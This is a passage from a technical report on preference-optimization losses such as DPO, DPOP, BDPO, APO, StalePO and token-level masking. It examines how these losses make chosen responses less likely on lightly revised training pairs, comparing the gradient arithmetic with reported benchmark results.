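The current model's share of the mixture is μ, between 0 and 1 (Cho and colleagues call it λ, which here already stands for the DPOP penalty). At μ = 1 the loss is plain DPO. At μ = 0.5, the value they recommend, the logarithm cannot fall below log 0.5 = −0.69. Lowering the rejected response's probability, even to zero, can therefore add at most 0.69 to the margin. Any further increase in the margin must come from raising the chosen response's probability.

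The parameters move along g_w − s · g_l, where

s = μ · e^Δ⁻ / (μ · e^Δ⁻ + 1 − μ)

At the start s equals μ, and it shrinks as the rejected response becomes less likely. In the running example with μ = 0.5, the first step leaves the chosen response's log-probability unchanged and lowers the rejected one's by 0.5. If the gradients stayed constant, the rejected response would settle where s = 0.4, about 0.4 below its reference log-probability. The chosen response would then gain 0.2 per step, so it is protected, but the margin would grow at a tenth of DPO's speed. For the near-copy, the downward push is so weak at first that both responses become more likely.

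Cho and colleagues also prove that if there is only one pair and the loss never increases during training, the chosen response keeps at least 1 − μ of its reference probability. With μ = 0.5, its log-probability can fall at most 0.69 below the reference value. The guarantee doesn't hold for each pair in a larger dataset, because the average loss can fall while the loss on an individual pair rises.

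Another of their theorems shows that, without limits on training, BDPO would give the chosen response a probability of 1 and the rejected one a probability of 0. They present this as an advantage over DPO, whose loss is just as low when the chosen response has a probability of 0.1, as long as the rejected one has a probability of 0. But a model that gives one response a probability of 1 has memorized it, so if that response is mediocre, the model that minimizes the BDPO loss is mediocre too.

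### Choosing a direction with anchored losses

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues start from this problem. Their Anchored Preference Optimization (APO) comes in two versions, one for chosen responses that are better than the model's own and one for chosen responses that are worse. With r⁺ = β · Δ⁺ and r⁻ = β · Δ⁻, the losses are

APO-zero = −σ(r⁺) + σ(r⁻)

APO-down = σ(r⁺) − σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

APO-zero uses separate loss terms to raise the likelihood of the chosen response and lower that of the rejected one. APO-down lowers both likelihoods, the rejected one's by more.

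APO-zero pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down, but a response doesn't always move the way it is pushed. The strength of each push is σ(r) · (1 − σ(r)), which peaks at 0.25 when r is zero. Both responses start at r = 0, so the first step points along g_w − g_l, as in DPO, and the chosen response in the running example would still fall. Later steps differ from DPO's because the two pushes are no longer equal. Once the rejected response has fallen by 20 and the chosen one by 4, with β = 0.1, the downward push has weakened to 0.105 and the upward push is still 0.240. The upward push is then more than twice the downward one, which is enough in this example for the chosen response to start rising.

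APO-down's first step is −g_l, because its two terms for the chosen response cancel. The chosen response's probability falls only if its gradient has a positive inner product with the rejected response's gradient, g_l, which is usually the case when the responses are similar.

On held-out pairs, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that APO-zero gave both responses their highest rewards (r⁺ and r⁻) and APO-down gave them their lowest, as intended. DPO's rewards followed APO-zero's at first and APO-down's later. This is some of the missing evidence for the pattern the gradient formulas suggest, in which the chosen response does well early in training and loses probability later.

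They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for 18 passes and, after each pass, tested it on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The model scored 41.45% before training. The table gives the change from that score in percentage points, first for the best of the 18 checkpoints and then for their average.

| Training pairs | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answers revised by GPT-4 Turbo | +0.55 / −1.68 | +7.65 / +2.93 | −1.05 / −5.22 |
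| Existing answers, mostly from weaker models | +1.10 / −0.74 | +0.80 / −1.99 | +2.70 / +0.64 |

Raising the probability of the chosen response helped when a stronger model had improved that response and hurt when a weaker model had written it. This is the best evidence among these experiments that a drop in the chosen response's probability can be either harmful or beneficial.

The 7.65-point gain is a generous figure because the best checkpoint was chosen using the benchmark itself. On a second version of the benchmark with different questions, APO-zero's average advantage over DPO on the revised pairs was 1.6 points, compared with 4.6 on the first. The revisions were also much more extensive than one-word corrections.

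### How the losses rate the same three outcomes

These losses behave differently on the three outcomes from the start of this report, all of which have the same DPO loss. The chosen response begins with a log-probability of −20 and the rejected one with −21, and β is 0.1. Lower values are better, but they can only be compared within a column because the losses have different scales.

| Outcome | DPO | DPOP, λ = 5 | DPO + NLL, α = 1 | BDPO, μ = 0.5 | APO-zero | APO-down |
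|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.69 | 0.69 | 20.7 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Chosen +4, rejected −12 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 16.2 | 0.49 | −0.37 | −0.23 |
| Chosen +18, rejected +2 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 2.2 | 0.17 | −0.31 | +0.03 |
| Chosen −4, rejected −20 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 24.2 | 0.87 | −0.28 | −0.43 |

With DPOP, the NLL term or BDPO, the last outcome gives a higher loss than no training. With APO-zero, it gives a lower loss than no training, but the reduction is the smallest of the three outcomes. With APO-down, it gives the lowest loss of the three.

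The preferred response can still become less likely under DPOP. If the rejected response's log-probability dropped by 40 instead of 20, the penalized margin would be −4 + 40 − 20 = 16, and the loss would be 0.18 again. Cho and colleagues criticize DPOP because the model can still reach the lowest possible loss by driving the rejected response's probability to zero.

### Other variants

In *ACPO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address models that process images as well as text. They argue that the preferred and rejected responses used to train these models share many correct words about the image, and that DPO makes those words less likely along with the mistakes. The table compares their method with three others.

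| Method | What it changes | Tested on | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-Shift (Yang and colleagues) | Weakens the rejected response's term by a preset amount | Ordinary preference data, including UltraFeedback | Higher chosen probability at the cost of a smaller margin |
| SquaredPO (*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*) | Divides β, separately for each response, by its current probability relative to its reference probability | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, four passes over the TL;DR summaries | Less displacement than DPO, with competitive benchmark scores |
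| ACPO (Huang and colleagues) | Weakens the rejected response's term once the margin reaches a target that grows with length | InternVL3 with 8 and 14 billion parameters, about 320,000 private pairs | Chosen reward stops falling, and scores are generally better than with DPO, DPO-Shift and three other losses |
| Comparison oracles (*ComPO*) | Replaces the gradient of the loss with comparisons between slightly altered copies of the model | Noisy pairs, with similar log-likelihoods | Less displacement |

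The theoretical argument for SquaredPO is that the DPO loss also follows from a flawed version of the original problem, which penalizes drift from the reference model only on responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has a higher reward than those in it, every optimal solution of that version cuts the probability of each response in the dataset to at most 1/e (about 37%) of its reference value. SquaredPO removes this forced cut because its penalty is smallest when a response stays at its reference probability.

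SquaredPO gives more weight than DPO to a fall in the chosen response's probability, but also to a fall in the rejected one's. With β = 0.1, if the chosen response stays level and the rejected one falls by 3 in log-probability, the scaled margin is 0.1 × 3 × e³ = 6.0 and the loss is close to zero. SquaredPO may therefore limit displacement partly because training effectively stops before lowering the rejected response's probability has lowered the chosen one's by much. In the reported results, SquaredPO had less displacement than DPO, and its scores were competitive but not clearly better.

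ACPO's loss is identical to DPO's until the margin reaches a target, so the chosen response has no protection before then. The target for the scaled margin is a constant times the combined number of tokens in the two responses. If the constant is 0.1, the target for the eight-word treaty sentences is 1.6, which is the scaled margin in the last row of the table of outcomes. By then, the chosen response's log-probability has already fallen by 4. For two 200-token responses, the target would be 40, and a near-copy whose margin grows slowly might never reach it.

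Huang and colleagues report higher chosen rewards and better answers with ACPO, including fewer invented details about images. But ACPO also adjusts its target for length, so the better answers may not come from the chosen responses' higher probability.

### Does a higher chosen probability bring better answers?

Cho and colleagues compared their method with DPO, DPOP and the NLL term on two benchmarks. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, and GSM8K has grade-school math problems.

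| Benchmark and model | DPO | DPOP | DPO + NLL | BDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.25 | 26.46 | 25.95 | 27.15 |
| IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.73 | 72.46 | 73.53 | 74.28 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 27.45 | 29.04 | 26.91 | 29.95 |

BDPO scored highest each time. DPOP beat DPO on the small model but not on the larger one, and the NLL term lowered the mathematics score. The differences are small, and an IFEval score has a sampling error of about two points because the test has only 541 prompts. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration only once and reported the best combination of learning rate and number of passes for each loss. They tracked the chosen responses' probabilities only on the 0.5-billion-parameter model, so the results for the larger one don't show whether the losses that better preserved those probabilities also scored higher.

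Pang and colleagues got very different results with Llama-3-8B and UltraFeedback. They compared MixDPO, their combination of DPO and supervised fine-tuning, with several remedies for displacement on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's. MixDPO's supervised stage used the 7,387 pairs with the smallest rating gaps. AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers.

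| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 3.73% | 10.19% |
| DPO | 9.37% | 16.77% |
| DPOP | 4.53% | 4.04% |
| DPO + NLL | 4.25% | 8.45% |
| Cal-DPO, another modified loss | 4.56% | 7.45% |
| DPO on the 90% of pairs kept by CHES | 8.13% | 13.91% |
| DPO on the 50% of pairs kept by CHES | 6.16% | 11.93% |
| MixDPO | 14.42% | 36.65% |

Every earlier remedy did worse than DPO. The three modified losses scored only slightly higher than the model with no preference training on the length-controlled measure, and lower than it on the raw measure. Razin and colleagues left open whether their CHES filter helps with general instruction following, and it did not help here (see the CHES rows).

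Pang and colleagues don't give the values of λ and α that they used in this comparison, and a badly chosen value could make either method perform poorly. They also don't report whether the chosen responses became more or less likely in these runs.

A plausible explanation is that the remedies worked as intended, but that this didn't help on the data used. A loss that holds the chosen response near its reference level also tends to hold the model near the reference model, and models trained with the modified losses do score close to the reference model. UltraFeedback's chosen responses also don't seem to be good examples to imitate. When Pang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on all of them, without any preference loss, both models had win rates below 3% on both measures.

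MixDPO supports this reading because it works only with a small amount of supervised learning. When Pang and colleagues moved about half of the pairs to the supervised stage, the length-controlled win rate fell from 14.42% to 3.80%. Some of MixDPO's advantage also comes from training on the clearest pairs first, which doesn't change the loss. MixDPO did worse than DPO on Arena-Hard, another benchmark with a judge model, where it won 16.6% of comparisons and DPO won 20.4%.

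In the refusal experiment of Razin and colleagues, by contrast, adding an NLL term stopped DPO from making the models less safe. The chosen responses were mostly refusals, which is how the developers wanted the models to answer. Together with the APO results, this suggests that keeping the chosen response from becoming less likely helps if that response is better than what the model would otherwise produce. A correct solution that replaces a faulty one meets this condition, but a response chosen only because the alternative was worse may not.

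### A small rating gap is not a small edit

The "small-margin" pairs in the title of Pang and colleagues' paper have similar ratings, but not necessarily similar wording. Pang and colleagues used a separate text-embedding model to measure the distance between the two responses' embeddings, and found that it was negatively correlated with the rating gap. Pairs with similar ratings therefore tended to have embeddings that were further apart. Pang and colleagues call this counterintuitive and suspect that the embedding model is responsible. Whatever the cause, the result gives no reason to think that the 7,387 pairs were light revisions.

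Another version of MixDPO uses embedding distance instead of the rating gap, which comes closer to a test on similar responses. Its length-controlled win rate was 8.75%, slightly below DPO's 9.37%, and its raw win rate was 19.13%, slightly above DPO's 16.77%. It also used a lower learning rate than the main version. MixDPO's large gains are therefore weak evidence about how to train on corrected copies.

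### DPO-Positive in Bielik 11B v2

The Bielik 11B v2 team used DPOP to train a released model. According to the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report*, they also tried DPO, reinforcement learning with a reward model, and three other preference methods. They settled on DPOP with β = 0.05 and λ = 2.5 and trained on about 72,000 pairs, some written or corrected by hand. They mainly wanted a consistent style and did not focus on safety.

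They justify the choice with earlier findings that DPOP outperforms DPO when the edit distance between the two responses is small. Their account of the training includes no scores comparing DPOP with DPO and no record of the chosen responses' probabilities. They report only that reinforcement learning did not improve on DPO. During DPOP training they monitored statistical properties of the model's weights to find layers that had trained too much or too little, which is a separate issue from displacement.

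The finished model did well on Polish benchmarks for its size, but those scores reflect the combined effect of DPOP, additional pre-training, supervised fine-tuning, and averaging the weights of three models from different phases of the DPOP run. The team removed pairs whose ratings differed by less than two points on a ten-point scale, which would discard cosmetic revisions but keep a one-word correction that fixes a serious error.

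The strength of the penalty is also uncertain. The report prints the DPOP loss with the penalty outside the factor β, whereas Pang and colleagues and Cho and colleagues both print it inside. While the penalty is active, λ = 2.5 multiplies the chosen gradient by 3.5 in the usual form and by 1 + λ/β, or 51, in the report's. If the team's code follows the report's formula, a developer who copies their λ into a standard implementation will get a much weaker penalty.

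## Does it help to control the loss token by token?

The remedies described so far act on the log-probability of a whole response, so they treat the corrected year in the treaty pair like the seven words around it, even though only the year makes one response better. A token-level loss can leave out the shared tokens, give the edited tokens more weight, or penalize changes in the model's predictions at every position. Each approach has improved results in at least one experiment, but none of those experiments tested DPO on pairs that differ as little as the treaty pair. Shared tokens can also lose probability even when the loss leaves them out.

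### Leaving shared tokens out

A mask gives each token a weight w, which is 1 if the token counts and 0 if it doesn't:

masked score = Σ wₜ · log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The DPO loss then uses this score in place of the full log-probability. The masked tokens stay in the model's context when it predicts later tokens.

Masking the shared prefix changes nothing in plain DPO, because the prefix terms already cancel. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025), which trains reasoning models on branches of a search tree, masks the prefix that two branches share in order to focus training on where they differ. This mask would matter only if the loss also had a term for one response alone, such as an NLL term, which would otherwise train the model on the prefix too.

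Masking the suffix makes a difference. In the earlier example, the two responses pushed "near" in opposite directions, with a net push of −0.1. The mask removes both pushes, leaving only the comparison of "1919" with "1918" after the same five words. If the scores can move freely, the log-probability of "1919" rises by 1.3 per unit step, however long the suffix is.

The suffix can still become less likely because its probability depends on the same parameters as the year's. Let e_w and e_l be the gradients for "1919" and "1918", and s the summed gradient of the shared text in the chosen response. With all the shared text masked, one training step gives

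change in chosen log-probability ≈ C · (e_w + s) · (e_w − e_l)

Suppose e_w = (1, 0), e_l = (0, 1), s = (0, 2) and C = 1. The corrected year gains 1, the shared text loses 2, and the whole response loses 1. The masked loss doesn't measure the fall in the shared text. Under plain DPO, a suffix that became less likely after "1919" than after "1918" would at least reduce the margin, so the mask removes a safeguard along with the harmful push.

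The mask also does not guarantee that the year itself becomes more likely. It leaves a choice between two single tokens, and when Razin and colleagues tested such choices, the chosen token lost probability if the hidden embedding could change during training.

Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, also point out that masked tokens still receive indirect gradients through shared parameters. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *WavAlign*, found a related problem in models that produce both text and speech, where updates that improved the content of an answer could disturb the sound of the voice. They therefore apply preference training only to the text tokens and use supervised learning to keep the speech tokens stable. A developer who masks the shared text of a revised pair may need a similar supervised term to keep the probability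 of that text stable.

### Masks for common tokens

A mask can also target particular tokens wherever they occur. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes masking special formatting tokens, such as the markers that open and end a message, in both responses. When these tokens counted towards the DPO loss, the models sometimes repeated text at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly. Meta's researchers suspected that this happened because DPO was raising and lowering the probability of the same tokens at once. They also added an NLL term with a weight of 0.2 to preserve the formatting and keep the chosen responses from losing probability.

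Saini and colleagues extend the idea to ordinary words. They count how often each token occurs in the training responses and mask the roughly 50 most frequent types, which include "the", "and", commas and line breaks. In one dataset, 69 token types made up 55% of all response tokens and 86% of the tokens that the two responses in a pair shared. These tokens are also of little use for predicting which response people prefer. When they gave a reward model only the frequent tokens of each response, its choices matched the human labels 51.7% of the time, barely better than chance. The match rate was 61.4% with only the remaining tokens and 67.8% with the full responses.

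On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the mask raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 50.43% to 53.06%. The gain depends heavily on the size of the mask:

| Token types masked | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| None (plain DPO) | 50.43% |
| About 25, most frequent | 48.15% |
| About 50, most frequent | 53.06% |
| About 100, most frequent | 42.70% |
| 50, chosen at random | 50.18% |

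Masking 25 frequent tokens did worse than masking none, though it should have brought part of the benefit if frequent tokens simply added noise. Either the method is very sensitive to this setting or the scores vary more between training runs than the reported uncertainties suggest.

A frequency mask is also poorly suited to lightly revised pairs. In the treaty sentence, it would remove "The" and "in", which cancel anyway, and keep "near" and "Paris", the suffix tokens that can cause trouble. It could even mask the correction itself. "And" and "or" are both on the list, so if an editor changed one to the other in a contract, the edited word would have no direct weight in the loss. This was much less of a risk for Saini and colleagues because they trained on separately sampled responses, which differ in many other places.

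### Giving the edited tokens more weight

The idea of weighting corrected text differently is older than DPO. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* describes work from 2023 in which Berger and colleagues compared a translation system's output with the human correction token by token. They gave tokens that appeared only in the uncorrected output a negative weight in the supervised loss, so training made those tokens less likely.

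*RLHF-V* (2023) brought this kind of weighting to DPO for models that answer questions about images. People corrected the parts of an answer that described things not in the picture. When the method, dense DPO, scores a response, it multiplies the log-probabilities of the corrected segments by a factor γ greater than 1. The rationale is that corrected segments reflect human judgment about invented details more directly than unchanged ones do, so they should count more. *RLHF-V* reports that this made answers more trustworthy.

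With this weighting, the suffix in the treaty pair could still outweigh the year's gain, but it would have to be longer. In the earlier calculation, 17 to 33 suffix tokens like "near" were enough to outweigh a gain of 1.3. With γ = 5, the year gains 6.5, and outweighing it would take 82 to 163 such tokens. A long answer corrected near its beginning could easily have that many.

*TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai et al., 2026) comes closest to testing such weights on lightly revised pairs. Its models play the therapist in Chinese-language dialogues with autistic children, and should not praise or go along with a child's wrong or evasive answer. A fine-tuned model wrote a reply to each such answer. If the reply was sycophantic, GPT-4.1 rewrote it with minimal changes to produce the chosen response. If it was acceptable, GPT-4.1 wrote a sycophantic version as the rejected response. An expert then checked the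 pairs, leaving 912 for training and 182 for testing.

TD-DPO finds the text that the two responses share and changes token weights only in the rejected response, where edited tokens get a weight of 2 and shared tokens get 0.5. Every token in the chosen response keeps a weight of 1. The table shows the proportion of replies that GPT-4.1 judged free of sycophancy.

| Model | Fine-tuned only | DPO | TD-DPO |
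|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-Chinese-8B-Chat | 60.99% | 78.57% | 88.46% |
| Yi-1.5-9B-Chat | 63.74% | 79.67% | 89.01% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 58.24% | 86.81% | 92.31% |

Lai and colleagues also found that, compared with the fine-tuned Qwen model, DPO and TD-DPO changed the probabilities of the edited tokens by similar amounts, but DPO changed those of the shared tokens more. DPO also made the model much less likely to stop at the end of a reference reply. Its replies to the test prompts averaged 17.8 tokens, up from 9.5 before DPO, and became more repetitive. With TD-DPO, they averaged 7.8 tokens.

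The end marker follows both responses in every pair, so it behaves like the last token of a shared suffix. The drop in its probability under DPO fits Yuan and colleagues' account of the suffix, and the longer, more repetitive replies resemble what Meta's researchers reported. Losing probability on this shared token does visible harm, because the model keeps generating text when it should stop.

Besides focusing the loss on the edit, TD-DPO also trains the model to make the shared prefix more likely. The prefix no longer cancels, because each of its tokens has weight 1 in the chosen response and 0.5 in the rejected one. The difference acts like an NLL term at half strength. The push on "near" changes from 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 to 0.4 − 0.25 = +0.15. Some of the improvement may therefore come from supervised learning on the shared text.

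Lai and colleagues strengthened this reward by lowering the weight of the shared tokens in the rejected response towards zero, and the results got worse. They report a consistent result for a stricter mask that ignores the shared tokens in both responses, and they conclude that these tokens keep the model stable. Since the stricter mask removes the reward, a moderate reward may work best.

These pairs were not very light revisions either. The replies were only about 13 to 17 characters long, and the two replies in a training pair were on average 37% similar, calculated from edit distance.

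### StalePO and the token-level constraint

Dhaipule and colleagues developed StalePO for a situation where the model should not imitate the chosen response. Amazon has many human corrections of translations produced by older systems. A newer model, GPT-OSS with 120 billion parameters, already translates better than the corrected texts in most respects. The corrections are still useful in a few others, notably for following the company's style guide, which calls for conversational Hindi instead of formal vocabulary derived from Sanskrit.

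With the corrections as chosen responses and the old output as rejected ones, StalePO combines three parts:

loss = σ(r⁺) − σ(r⁺ − r⁻) + λ · max(0, −Δᵇ)

r = β · (Δ + α · D)

The first two terms are the APO-down loss, which tends to lower the probability of both responses, especially the rejected one. The third term is an anchor that applies only when a translation the new model produced before training becomes less likely than it originally was. Δᵇ is the change in that translation's log-probability. The anchor has the same form as the DPOP penalty but protects the model's own translation instead of the chosen response.

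D is the token-level part. At each position in a response, it measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the reference model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and adds up the results. A sum of log-probabilities can stay the same when one token's probability rises and another's falls, but both changes increase D, so they can't cancel out.

For a token in the rejected response, with current probability p and reference probability p₀, the push on its score is proportional to

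−(1 − p) + α · (p₀ − p)

The second term pulls the token back towards its reference probability. Suppose "near" had a probability of 0.5 after "1918" and has fallen to 0.3. With α = 0.25, the setting that worked best, the downward push is 0.7 and the upward pull is 0.05. The pull stays weaker than the push for any α up to 1, the largest value tested. So if the scores can move freely, the token-level part slows the movement at each position but doesn't set a limit on it.

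For English to Hindi, Dhaipule and colleagues kept about 24,000 corrections that modernized the style or fixed punctuation. They tested the models on 5,000 text segments, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge the output on seven checks of qualities such as terminology, accuracy, style and fluency. The table gives changes from the untrained model in percentage points. Amazon doesn't disclose the absolute pass rates.

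| Training | Style | Accuracy | Fluency | Passes all seven checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on the corrections | +2.0 | +1.5 | +12.1 | +1.8 |
| DPO | +1.0 | −0.3 | +0.7 | −0.4 |
| DPO with the token-level part | +1.4 | +0.5 | +1.8 | +0.5 |
| DPO with the anchor | +1.2 | −0.4 | +0.9 | −0.2 |
| APO-down | +2.3 | −1.2 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| APO-down with the anchor | +15.4 | −6.4 | +16.9 | +7.4 |
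| StalePO (all three parts) | +20.9 | −5.4 | +16.5 | +14.9 |

Professional translators checked 2,000 of the segments and found a similar overall gain of 13.8 points. They found a fluency gain of 37.3 points, much larger than Claude found, and a smaller accuracy loss of 3.5 points. For English to Turkish, with about 10,000 unfiltered corrections, StalePO gained 4.6 points and DPO lost 0.2. No human evaluation supports the Turkish result.

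The lower accuracy is a real drawback for a translation system. The model sometimes simplified text it should have translated in full. According to the human ratings, most of the decline came from minor untranslated passages, while mistranslations and omissions hardly increased.

Dhaipule and colleagues conclude that all three parts are necessary. Their experiments support this for the anchor, since the gains disappear without it. The downward loss and the anchor produce half of the improvement without the token-level part, so that part is helpful but not essential. They did not test the anchor and the token-level part without the downward loss. They also trained each method only once, and the reported variation comes only from generating translations five times, so some of the difference between +7.4 and +14.9 could be due to chance in training.

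StalePO is meant to make the chosen response less likely, so displacement is not always a fault. Dhaipule and colleagues describe the downward movement as a tendency and don't report the chosen responses' log-probabilities, but *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* measured them in a related experiment. Training with IPO on corrected German translations reduced the likelihood of both the corrections and the raw output, with a larger reduction for the raw output. Yet the average quality score of the model's translations rose from 94.3 to 95.9 out of 100. In both cases, the model could learn what to avoid from the corrections, even though they weren't the best available translations.

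These results also provide little evidence about one-word edits, because the Hindi corrections averaged about 43 edits per 100 words. When a correction is better than anything the model would write, Dhaipule and colleagues themselves recommend a method that trains the model to imitate it.

### Training on the correction alone

A developer can also drop the rejected response. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* does this for instructions about how a model should reason, such as reasoning in a given language or without commas. The model writes a reasoning trace, and an editor (a script or GPT-5) finds the first place where the trace breaks the instruction. The editor replaces as little text as possible, and the model continues from the corrected point. This repeats until the trace complies, up to ten times.

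The loss is ordinary cross-entropy, −log π, on only the replaced tokens, which come in spans averaging fewer than two tokens. A KL term keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original model on the text that the model wrote after each correction.

In the treaty example, the model would learn "1919" after "The treaty was signed in". There is no rejected gradient to pull the chosen token down, so a small enough step on this example alone always makes "1919" more likely. With the earlier probabilities of 0.3 for "1919", 0.6 for "1918" and 0.1 for another year, and scores free to move, a unit step changes the log-probabilities as follows:

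| Loss on the year alone | "1919" | "1918" |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | +0.86 | −0.44 |
| DPO | +1.30 | −0.70 |

Cross-entropy lowers the probability of "1918" only because the probabilities must add up to one. DPO also lowers it directly, which separates the probabilities of the two years faster but brings back the risk of displacement.

The experiments used Qwen3-32B. The first two columns give the share of traces that followed the instruction, and the last gives accuracy on olympiad mathematics problems without any such instruction.

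| Training | Trained instructions | New instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 2% | 61% |
| Cross-entropy on the whole corrected traces | 40.3% | 5% | 61% |
| Cross-entropy on the edits, with the KL term | 87% | 68.4% | 57% |
| Cross-entropy on the edits, without the KL term | 85% | 30% | not reported |
| Edits made afresh during training, with the KL term | 97% | 34% | 59% |

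The second and third rows use the same traces, so the large difference between them comes from the loss. Restricting the loss to the edits changes which tokens are trained on, but it also gives each edited token more weight. If 10 tokens in a 1,000-token trace are edited, each has a weight of 1/1,000 when the loss averages over the whole trace and 1/10 when it averages over the edits alone. Supervised training on whole traces with much heavier weights on the edits would show how much the remaining text matters.

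The comparison with DPO is still open. For future work, the paper outlines a DPO loss that would directly lower the probability of the original mistake. There is no shared suffix and the prefix tokens don't contribute to the loss, so it is equivalent to masked DPO on the edited span. It could still cause the displacement seen with single tokens.

### What the surrounding text contributes

The edited tokens don't always contain the whole correction. If an editor deletes a false sentence, the chosen response has no edited tokens. With a mask that keeps only edited tokens, DPO then has no chosen tokens to make more likely, and the margin can grow only if the deleted sentence becomes less likely. The model should learn to continue with the text that followed the deleted sentence, but both responses contain that text, so the mask excludes it. The minimal-edits method avoids this problem by training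 on the first token that differs from the original trace at that position, even if the same token occurs later in the original.

A change can also affect whether the rest of an answer is right. If an editor corrects a number in the first line of a solution but overlooks a later line that depends on it, that line stays the same in both responses and is now wrong in the chosen one. Masking the shared text avoids rewarding the line, whereas an NLL term on the whole chosen response would train the model to reproduce the inconsistency. But if the shared text after the edit fits the correction, masking discards a good example of how to continue. The minimal-edits method avoids keeping text written for the mistake by letting the model write its own continuation.

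A KL term on the text outside the edit also helps keep the model stable. Without it, compliance with new instructions fell from 68.4% to 30%, although compliance with the trained ones hardly changed. A developer who checked only the kind of error that the edits correct would have missed most of the damage. The strict mask of Lai and colleagues and the anchor in StalePO fit the same pattern. For a lightly revised pair, it therefore seems better to exclude the shared text from the preference comparison and constrain it with a separate term than to leave it unsupervised. No experiment has yet compared these options on one-word corrections while recording the chosen response's log-probability separately for the prefix, the edit and the suffix.

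## Are lightly revised pairs worse training data than pairs of separate answers?

Existing comparisons do not show that revised pairs are worse in general than pairs of separate answers. In some, revised pairs produced the better model, and in others the result depended on the loss function. But nearly all of these revisions changed much of the text, so single-word corrections are almost untested.

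Researchers nevertheless give opposite advice. Some recommend clearly distinct responses, because similar ones can cause displacement. Others recommend responses that differ only in what makes one better, because DPO also learns any other difference between them.

### The case for clearly distinct pairs

Displacement is the main argument for distinct pairs. Another is that a light edit has to create the whole preference margin with only a few changed words. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* makes this point about IPO, which trains every pair towards the same fixed margin. With β = 0.1, that margin is 5. If ten words differ, each can contribute 0.5. If only the year differs in the treaty sentence and the suffix contributes nothing, the ratio of the probability of "1919" to that of "1918" must grow by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. DPO has no fixed target and keeps increasing the margin. A margin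 of 16, as in the earlier examples, would require the ratio to grow by a factor of almost 9 million.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, give a more general reason. Let π_w be the distribution of chosen responses to a prompt and π_l the distribution of rejected ones. They prove that the model with the lowest DPO loss satisfies

π(y | x) ∝ [π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x)]^(1/β) · π₀(y | x)

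With β = 0.1, if a response is twice as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones, DPO multiplies its reference probability by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, before normalization. If the chosen and rejected distributions are identical, the ratio between them is 1 everywhere and the model learns nothing.

This supports distinct texts less than it may seem to, because similar texts can come from very different distributions. If every chosen response has "1919" where the rejected one has "1918", the texts can be nearly identical even though the distributions do not overlap. The proof also assumes that the two responses are drawn independently, but an editor produces a revision by changing the rejected response.

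Experimental evidence supports using pairs that differ clearly in quality. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) built pairs from responses at set positions in the distribution of reward scores. Results were usually best when the chosen response scored two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected one scored two below it. Pairs with small reward margins worked poorly, though none made the model worse than it was before DPO. But a one-word correction can have a large reward margin, so these results are not evidence against light edits.

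### The case for pairs that differ only in what matters

Two separately written answers differ in length, tone, structure and often content. DPO can widen the margin through any of these differences, whether or not they explain the preference. *SPaR* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt that asks for a story ending with a particular sentence. Two independent answers may tell different fairy tales, although only the last sentence decides which answer is right.

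They tested this idea on two artificial tasks. In the first, the model had to write a given letter a given number of times, in upper or lower case. The rejected response was always in lower case and had the wrong number of letters. The chosen response had the right number, either in lower case too (a refined pair) or in upper case (an interfering pair). With interfering pairs, the model quickly learned to use upper case but counted less accurately than with refined pairs.

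In the second task, the model had to write a story with a given first and last sentence, and the rejected response lacked one of them. The preferred response in a refined pair was the same story with the missing sentence added, while an interfering pair used a different story. Refined pairs again worked better, and interfering pairs made the model less accurate than before training.

These refined pairs are much closer to true light revisions than most. If the rejected response has ten letters and the chosen one twelve, the only change is two added letters. When a story's first sentence is missing, everything after it is a shared suffix, where Yuan and colleagues' account predicts probability will fall. The training still worked, but Cheng and colleagues report accuracy for these tests, not the probability of the chosen responses, so displacement could have occurred without affecting accuracy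 on either task.

Their full method has a model criticize and refine its own failed answers, then trains it with DPO on each failed answer paired with its successful refinement. Over three rounds, the average score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on IFEval, the benchmark of checkable instructions, rose from 78.0% to 81.8%. Leaving out the refinement data lowered scores by 1.6 to 2.6 points on the two strict IFEval measures and by 3.1 points on a second benchmark. The refinement pairs were only slightly more alike than pairs of independently sampled responses, with an average string similarity of 0.90 compared with 0.85.

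*DCRM* provides related evidence by comparing two ways of labeling the same response pairs. Each pair had one response from Gemma-2-9B and one from a weaker Mistral model. When a reward model chose the better response, training raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of Llama-3.2-1B from 14.15% to 20.01%. When Gemma's response was always labeled as chosen, training lowered it to 10.31%. Huang and Goyal found consistent style differences between the two models, such as more emojis in Gemma's responses, and the trained model learned them.

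Always choosing Gemma's response also mislabeled about 30% of the pairs by the reward model's standard, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of style. The effect was also much smaller for a Llama-2 model, whose win rate rose from 12.57% before training to 14.13% with the reward model's labels and 13.26% with Gemma's response always chosen.

 

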